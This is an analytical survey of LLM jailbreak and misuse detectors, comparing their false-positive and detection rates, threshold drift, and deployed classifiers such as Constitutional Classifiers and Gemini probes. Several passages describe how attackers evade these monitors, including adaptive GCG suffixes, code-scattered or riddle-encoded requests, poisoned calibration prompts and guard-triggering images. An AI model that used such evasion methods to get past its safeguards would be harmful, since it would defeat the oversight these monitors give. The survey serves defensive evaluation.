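With a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. AUROC is again in brackets.

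| Model | MTK | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | Linear probe | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 12.5% (0.935) | 22.0% (0.937) | 7.9% (0.893) | 36.3% (0.950) | 17.1% (0.574) |
| Llama-3 | 17.4% (0.962) | 20.0% (0.947) | 1.2% (0.591) | 41.6% (0.938) | 16.0% (0.595) |
| Mistral | 16.0% (0.943) | 17.8% (0.786) | 0.8% (0.626) | 28.6% (0.881) | 12.3% (0.588) |
| Vicuna | 36.9% (0.912) | 21.3% (0.806) | 26.8% (0.930) | 18.8% (0.889) | 8.5% (0.521) |

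The Llama-2 row shows that a detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. The perplexity filter ranks requests only slightly better than chance overall, yet it catches more attacks than MTK at this false-positive rate. SAA prompts have strange suffixes that make them very improbable as text, so the filter catches all of them, but it catches few of the fluent attacks. On Llama-3, MTK has the highest AUROC, but the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks.

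At exactly 1% FPR and a base rate of 1%, a detector with the best TPR in the table, 41.6%, would have a PPV of about 30%, so about 70% of the inputs it flagged would be false alarms.

### The claims for MTK

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the researchers behind the blank-image study, introduced MTK in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They report average AUROCs of 0.923 to 0.953 on the same four models, close to the 0.912 to 0.962 in *Beyond AUROC*. The two papers therefore largely agree on how well MTK ranks requests, but they give very different impressions of how much it would protect a live service.

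MTK's headline result is a TPR of 95% on Llama-2 at an FPR of 5%, with Dolly as the harmless set and GCG as the attack. Tehabsim and colleagues nearly reproduced this with a Dolly threshold, detecting 92.9% of attacks from a GCG variant, but they detected 42.9% with the ToxicChat threshold. The 42.9% figure is based on only 42 prompts, and on the other three models MTK still detected 88% to 95% of the same kind of attack. GCG is one of the easier families for MTK, so the headline result is weak evidence of how well MTK detects SAA or Zulu attacks.

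Zhang and colleagues also tested GCG at lower FPRs. MTK's TPR was 93% at a 5% FPR, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%, higher at every level than that of either rival in the comparison. They acknowledge that all the methods perform poorly at 0.1%.

MTK's reported FPR on OR-Bench is only 2%. This is lower than its FPR on ordinary instructions, which is odd because OR-Bench prompts sound risky. One likely reason is that a quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts also come from OR-Bench. Giving OR-Bench prompts to the rival detectors reduced their false alarms too, but usually lowered their TPR, so familiarity with OR-Bench may not explain all of MTK's advantage.

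Results for MTK also depend on which reference prompts it draws. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference prompts but kept the test prompts and the anomaly detector fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. In a broader test of about 50 random seeds, which also varied the test prompts, the seed in the released code had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second-highest on Llama-2. They draw no conclusion about why the developers used those seeds. Reporting the median over many draws would avoid the question of why a particular seed was chosen.

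*Beyond AUROC* tests four models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might give detectors clearer or weaker signals. It adapts the original code for GradSafe on three of the models and for HiddenDetect on all four, and the released MTK code doesn't include the original thresholding procedure, so the tables aren't a fair ranking of the methods. The TPRs are calculated over all attack prompts, whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm. Low TPRs could therefore do less practical damage than the tables suggest.

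### Detectors for models that read images

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called LoD on three models that accept images. A linear classifier at each layer estimates the probability that a request is unsafe. A small neural network, trained only on harmless requests, then reconstructs these probabilities. The reconstruction should be accurate for harmless requests, so a large error counts as a sign of an attack. LoD's training uses plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks.

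The table compares LoD with five earlier detectors. Each cell gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, then the AUROC, both averaged over six attacks.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 48.7% (0.982) | 76.4% (0.984) | 71.7% (0.971) |
| GradSafe | 9.0% (0.635) | 64.7% (0.941) | 17.6% (0.644) |
| HiddenDetect | 26.5% (0.823) | 13.5% (0.775) | 12.4% (0.829) |
| CIDER | 4.7% (0.443) | 7.8% (0.567) | 2.4% (0.485) |
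| JailGuard | 0.5% (0.476) | 0.1% (0.477) | 1.9% (0.592) |
| MirrorCheck | 0.4% (0.562) | 0% (0.503) | 0.3% (0.596) |

LoD is clearly the best of the six on average, both in AUROC and in TPR at a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUROC is almost the same on LLaVA and Qwen, but its TPR differs by 28 percentage points. The test used at most 400 harmless items, so the 1% rate corresponds to four false positives or fewer.

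The MML attack shows the same problem as SAA. LoD's AUROC on MML is between 0.88 and 0.96, but its TPR at 1% FPR is zero on all three models. On LLaVA, every MML prompt scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while some harmless requests scored as high as 0.75. A threshold that lets 99% of harmless requests through is higher than every MML score. At a looser threshold, meant to flag 10% of harmless requests, LoD's F1 on MML is 0.955, which implies that it catches nearly all of these attacks.

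The choice of harmless requests affects these results as much as the choice of detector. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used harmless items from SEED-Bench in its main test, while the later version used MM-Vet2. Both datasets are general benchmarks of questions about images. The next table averages results across the five attacks that appear in both versions.

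| Harmless test items | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| MM-Vet2 | 48.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

In the earlier version's main tables, LoD appears to detect nearly all attacks at a 1% FPR. The harmless MM-Vet2 items include tasks such as writing code to reproduce a figure, and LoD gives some of them anomaly scores as high as those of attacks.

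In the earlier version, Liang and colleagues also took their working thresholds from a third benchmark, MOAT, choosing the score that 10% of MOAT items exceeded. On all three models, the harmless MM-Vet2 items scored above that threshold on average. They don't report the resulting FPR, but it was probably well over 10%. They nevertheless described the MOAT thresholds as generalising well, based on F1 scores measured with SEED-Bench. In the later version, they took the thresholds from held-out MM-Vet2 items, which avoids the mismatch in the test but doesn't show whether the thresholds would transfer to a real service.

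Zhang and colleagues looked at harder harmless cases, using image-and-text prompts that look malicious but aren't. The attacks came from MM-SafetyBench. They report the FPR and the precision of each detector but not the TPR, which follows from the other two if the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, as they say all their evaluations did:

TPR = FPR × precision / (1 − precision)

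| Detector | FPR, Qwen-VL | FPR, LLaVA-1.6 | Precision, LLaVA-1.6 | Implied TPR, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 23.6% | 44.5% | 58.6% | 63% |
| JailDAM | 21.4% | 27.1% | 62.4% | 45% |
| HiddenDetect | 11.5% | 23.4% | 57.7% | 32% |
| MirrorCheck | 18.3% | 21.0% | 76.9% | 70% |
| ECSO | 24.7% | 14.7% | 71.4% | 37% |
| CIDER | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 2% |
| MTK | 7.3% | 1.4% | 95.4% | 29% |

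JailGuard flags 44.5% of the harmless prompts on LLaVA, and its likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. If the published precision is right, CIDER flags harmless prompts more often than attacks. MTK has by far the highest likelihood ratio, about 21, but at its low FPR it apparently catches only 29% of attacks. Its reference bank contains 50 prompts from the same benchmark as the harmless test prompts, so its FPR may be higher on prompts from other sources.

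None of these studies measured false positives on images that people had sent to a live service. ToxicChat and WildChat contain real prompts, but *Beyond AUROC* used them only to test text models. Every harmless test item for models that read images came from a benchmark. A better test would set the threshold on logged harmless requests from one period and measure the FPR on requests from a later period, with separate rates for common image types such as screenshots, documents and photographs. It would also include harmless images in the formats that attackers use. For example, one of the six attacks on LoD hides requests in flowcharts, so the test would measure how often a detector flags ordinary flowcharts. Detectors for audio and video need the same tests.

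### Model updates

A threshold that was right when an operator set it can become wrong when the model behind the detector changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on text models and set each threshold for a 1% FPR. They then replaced the model with a related or newer version and left the probe and threshold alone. They studied 18 combinations of update and dataset, including these four:

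| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data. An evaluator who tested only harmful prompts would think the update had made the probe twice as good. In the last case, the probe stopped flagging half the harmful prompts it used to catch. AUROC barely changed in either case because the update mostly shifted and stretched all the scores together, which preserves their order but moves many of them across the threshold.

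The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those ten come from a first group of nine, which mostly replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Few operators would make that change to a live service. The second group of nine is closer to ordinary upgrades, and the FPR at least doubled in two of its combinations and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differ in data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference between them. Threshold failures in three of nine upgrades still justify a check after each one.

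To do the check, an operator only has to run the stored calibration prompts through the new model and count how many exceed the old threshold. In the first group, tested at many layers, this count caught 93.6% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on AUROC. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target in all nine combinations in the first group, with no new labels. It also lowered the TPR in the first row of the table from 79.1% to 35.1%, which removed the apparent improvement.

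Resetting the threshold creates a new weakness if an attacker can tamper with the stored calibration prompts. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 harmless calibration prompts with harmful ones that had very high scores. Those ten made up the full 1% of prompts allowed to score above the threshold, so the new threshold rose above the scores of all the harmless prompts, and the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests. They assume the attacker has this access and don't show that anyone does. Their results concern linear probes on text models, and we don't yet know how far thresholds move when an image-reading model changes.

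### Harmless images made to trigger a guard

An attacker can also raise the FPR without touching the model or the calibration data. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless images in ways people would not notice so that guards would reject them. The attacker would post such images online and wait for other people to use them in ordinary requests. Four multimodal guards rejected the altered images 78% to 84% of the time, even though the attacker didn't know what text users would add. The attack assumes full access to the guard's parameters, which is realistic for openly released guards but not for most private ones.

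If 1% of the harmless images that a service receives had been altered this way, and 80% of those triggered the guard, an FPR of 1% would rise to about 1.8%. The altered images could also weaken detection if they got into the calibration data of a guard with a graded score, because the threshold would have to rise to keep the FPR at its target.

### Attackers who adapt

Some security researchers would object to this approach because an ROC curve shows performance on a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers adapt. In their view, a detector with a TPR of 90% at a 1% FPR on last year's attacks could fall to a TPR of zero within a week of release.

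The experiments by Zhang and colleagues give this objection a lot of support. They fixed each detector's threshold at a 5% FPR on harmless prompts, then let an attacker with full knowledge of the detector optimise a suffix against it. The attacker minimised

(1 − λ) × jailbreak loss + λ × evasion loss,

where the first loss is low when the model starts to comply, the second is low when the detector sees nothing wrong, and λ sets the balance between them. The table shows the TPR before and after the attacker adapted. SaP and HSF are two more detectors that read hidden states.

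| Detector | Ordinary GCG, Llama-2 | Adaptive GCG, Llama-2 | Adaptive GCG, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

Four of the five detectors became nearly useless on Vicuna, and three did on Llama-2. ROC curves drawn from ordinary GCG attacks could not have shown that this would happen.

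The objection, however, applies to the TPR and not to the FPR. A threshold set on ordinary users' requests still limits how many of them the detector blocks, unless someone interferes with the users' images. Adaptive tests need that fixed threshold too, because without it a defender could appear robust by flagging almost everything. A sensible test keeps the threshold and measures the TPR twice, first on known attacks and then on attacks optimised against the detector at that threshold. The first TPR indicates how well the detector catches people who copy published jailbreaks, and the second how well it catches a determined opponent.

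A detector that withstands an adaptive test may still fail against a better attack. This applies to MTK, whose score depends on the ordering of neighbours. An attacker can't optimise that ordering directly, so Zhang and colleagues had to use three indirect substitutes for the evasion loss. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer. They also estimate the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection (17% for MTK on Llama-2) by multiplying the success rate by the miss rate. This estimate is accurate only if detected and undetected attacks succeed equally often. Liang and colleagues did not test LoD against adaptive attacks and list this as a limitation.

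Attackers may be able to evade a detector without optimising anything themselves. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests at a 5% false-positive rate, MTK caught an average of 74.2% of attacks on Llama-3 but only 0.2% of SAA prompts, which anyone could copy from public files.

Defenders can adapt as well, though improving detection of one attack may weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, a trade-off most operators would accept. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

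## Error rates reported for deployed systems and products

Developers can run a detector on their customers' requests, which outside researchers can rarely do. The figures developers publish describe real traffic, but most measure how often a safeguard activated, whether or not the request was harmful.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built guards called Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. A language model wrote the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier reads the request, and another scores the reply as the guarded model writes it and can cut it off.

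The paper's summary reports that thousands of hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a field. It also reports that refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but that result comes from different classifiers.

| Classifiers | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | Test against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Refused about 44% | About 4,700 hours of attacks by people |
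| Improved, same weapons policy | Flagged about 1.74% | Replay of a sample of those attacks |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | Raised refusals by 0.38 points | Synthetic jailbreaks |

In the human test, about 183 active participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype refused 44% of its traffic, and few people would use a service that refused so often. Its resistance may not carry over to versions that refuse far less.

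The chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 random conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.59 points. On synthetic jailbreaks of kinds absent from the training data, attack success fell from 86% to under 5%. Because the classifiers leave the model unchanged, they stopped at least 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset.

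The effect also varies widely between users. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. They flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. A research chemist could therefore be blocked far more often than the 0.38-point average.

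### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that attackers got past the first version. Some scattered a request across pieces of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words, which appeared harmless when the classifier checked only the reply. The new system evaluates each reply together with the request.

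The system works in two stages. A linear probe on the model's internal state scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two. The first stage can raise many false alarms, since only about one in 110 escalated exchanges is finally flagged. OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first tier detects the topic of biology instead of jailbreaks. The share of traffic that triggers a topic detector like this is not a measure of how much traffic is harmful.

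From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live requests without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their results include a closer comparison.

| System | Compute, relative to last generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
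|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. The production system refuses less than the last generation but more than the two systems between them.

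The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in the models guarded, the questions and the payments to testers. A vulnerability counted as serious only if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail. The rate per attempt therefore isn't a miss rate, because many single harmful answers could get through without counting. Still, the prototype that people attacked in 2025 refused about 44% of traffic, while the production system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of human attacks with a flag rate of only 0.05%.

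Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the first two systems in the table would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than that in production. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds set on curated instructions produced far too many false alarms on real prompts. Calibrating on real users' prompts seems to have worked better here, although one example can't show that it always will.

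### Probes for Gemini and for coding agents

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, reports both false positive and false negative rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal state and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed. The table compares the probe the researchers selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same requests.

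| Test set | Error | Probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests with very long context | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plain attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
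| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Running the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. The probe's errors depend heavily on the kind of request, and neither detector is better on every kind. If one request in a thousand were a plain attack and the rest were ordinary short requests, about 12% of the probe's flags would be correct. A combined system that sent Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain had a lower overall error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

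Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by minimising 50 × FPR + 5 × the miss rate, measured on ordinary requests and plain attacks. This weighting treats one miss as about as bad as 10 false alarms at a base rate of 1%, 100 at 0.1% and 1,000 at 0.01%. These numbers are a tenth of those the Youden index implies, which makes sense for a service that should almost never interrupt ordinary users. Most developers don't publish enough information for this calculation.

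In November 2026, the developer Reflection AI published a similar detector for its own model, Beam, which works as an agent on long tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions in a difficult validation set. At that threshold, the detector flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the matching test set, 5.73% of a separate set of harmless security requests, and only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. An operator who used the validation rate to predict false alarms in ordinary coding work would have expected about nine times as many as occurred.

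The detector's headline TPR of 93.1% can't be combined with the 5.44% into a likelihood ratio, because the TPR is the share of harmful passages flagged and the 5.44% is a share of whole sessions. The test also leaves out passages that the labelling model could not classify consistently, which are probably among the hardest.

Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Counting flagged attacks as blocked reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful goals with at least one successful attack fell from 77 to 16, out of 88. An attacker who can keep trying would care more about those 16 goals than about the 0.56% success rate. The attacks weren't designed to evade this detector, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

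### Trigger rates for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic said when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. When they trigger, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A false alarm therefore usually gives the user a lower-quality answer, which is a much smaller loss than a refusal.

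The 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++ because the 5% is a share of sessions, not queries. If a session contained 20 harmless requests and false alarms were independent, an FPR of 0.26% per request would trigger the safeguards in 5% of sessions.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That is a good argument for releasing the model with sensitive safeguards, but it is less reassuring for biologists and security researchers, who may trigger them in most sessions.

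In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the removed fallbacks were false alarms. If all of them were, at most about 15% of the original fallbacks were correct. If some of the removed fallbacks were correct, the update also lowered the TPR. In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

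Outsiders can measure some error rates without access to customers' traffic. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* estimates the false-positive rate on harmless exam questions by sending them to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so such a measurement can quickly go out of date.

### Independent comparisons of products

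Operators who don't build their own models can buy or download a guard, but vendors' tests are a poor basis for choosing one. For example, one public index of 24 guards comes from a company whose own products lead most of the index's categories.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, an independent benchmark that sorts text prompts by how harmful they are and by whether they use a jailbreak. It covers 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. General language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful did much better than specialised products. Some products recognised familiar jailbreak templates but missed nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. The comparison was harsh on products sold only as jailbreak detectors, but an operator who used one as its only guard would still miss such requests.

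Detecting jailbreaks counts for a quarter of the BELLS score, detecting plain harmful requests for another quarter, and not flagging plain harmless requests for half. A guard that flagged every request would score 50%, and so would a guard that flagged none. A guard that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would score 75%, even though it would also block harmless requests written in those templates, because the score doesn't include such requests.

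*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor study, tested those requests on 33 systems from 17 developers and partly reversed the earlier finding. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised guards now match the best general models and are several times faster. On jailbreaks, general models still have the better balance of errors. The table shows averages over four sets of jailbreaks. The added d' column is approximate because it is calculated from averaged rates.

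| System | Attacks detected | Harmless requests flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 1.4 |

Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detects the most attacks but barely distinguishes them from harmless requests in the same format. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the main improvement in newer or larger models is that they raise fewer false alarms. The d' values suggest that GPT-5.4 does so because it has a stricter threshold for flagging than GPT-5.2, with about the same discrimination, and that Sonnet 4.6 does so because it separates attacks from harmless requests better than Sonnet 4.5.

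I think Lakera Guard's FPR of 81.9% on harmless requests in jailbreak templates matters little for most ordinary traffic, because people rarely write such requests. However, fiction writers and role-players do send elaborate prompts that look like jailbreaks. Even if only one harmless request in a thousand had this form, Lakera Guard's errors on those requests would add 0.08 percentage points to its overall FPR, which is more than the entire flag rate of Anthropic's production system.

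On plain requests, Qwen3Guard, the best specialised guard, detected 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The absence of false positives needs caution because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline cases, and zero out of 300 is compatible with an FPR of about 1%, which is high enough to make most flags wrong where attacks are rare. None of the tests used live traffic.

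Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in their first run. A small Mistral model had a suspiciously high score of about 97%, and another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Vendors who generate test prompts with a model related to their own guard could unintentionally gain a similar advantage.

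### What a flag rate leaves unknown

The developers' figures differ in what they count and in whether anyone knew that the flagged cases were harmless.

| System | Published rate | Counted per | Cases chosen as harmless? | Detection of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons | 0.38 points | Conversation | No | At least 94% of synthetic attacks that would have worked |
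| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | Query | No | Vulnerabilities per attempt only |
| Fable 5 safeguards | Under 5% | Session | No | Not given with the trigger rate |
| Gemini probe | 0.7% | Request | Yes | 58% to 98%, by type of attack |
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.56% | Coding session | Yes | 93.1% of harmful passages |

In their main results, the four papers behind this table don't report separate error rates for requests with images. Some people who attacked Anthropic's 2025 prototype hid text in images, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how often that worked. An operator whose customers mostly send screenshots and photographs can't assume that any of these rates apply.

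A flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so it is not an FPR. However, the FPR can't exceed the flag rate unless the detector flags harmful requests less often than it flags traffic overall. For Constitutional Classifiers++, the FPR on Sonnet 4.5's traffic was therefore almost certainly no more than 0.05%. The PPV is π × TPR divided by the flag rate, so it depends on the base rate, which these developers treat as low without publishing a figure.

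Public prompt collections can't simply supply the missing base rates, because the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat or WildChat is not the share that asks for help with weapons, and the people who wrote them may differ from a particular service's users. The base rates below are therefore assumptions. The table also assumes a TPR of 95%, similar to what the 2025 classifiers achieved on synthetic attacks. In every row, the classifier flags 500 requests per million.

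| Assumed base rate | Harmful requests per million | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | About 10 | About 490 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 405 | 19% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 285 | 215 | 57% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Two classifiers can have the same published flag rate even if nearly all of one's flags are wrong and nearly all of the other's are right. If the TPR is 95%, the base rate can't be much above 0.05%, or there would be more than 500 flags per million requests. If the TPR is lower, the base rate could be higher. Reviewing flagged requests could establish the PPV, but estimating the TPR also requires reviewing unflagged requests, which developers seldom do.

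At a base rate of 0.01% and a TPR of 95%, reviewers sampling unflagged traffic at random would have to read about 200,000 requests to find one missed attack. With a two-stage system, they can instead sample the exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second stage let through, which make up about 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's system. If all the missed attacks were among these exchanges, reviewers would find one in about every 11,000. But this sample would exclude attacks that the first stage missed, so reviewers would still need to read some of the remaining traffic.
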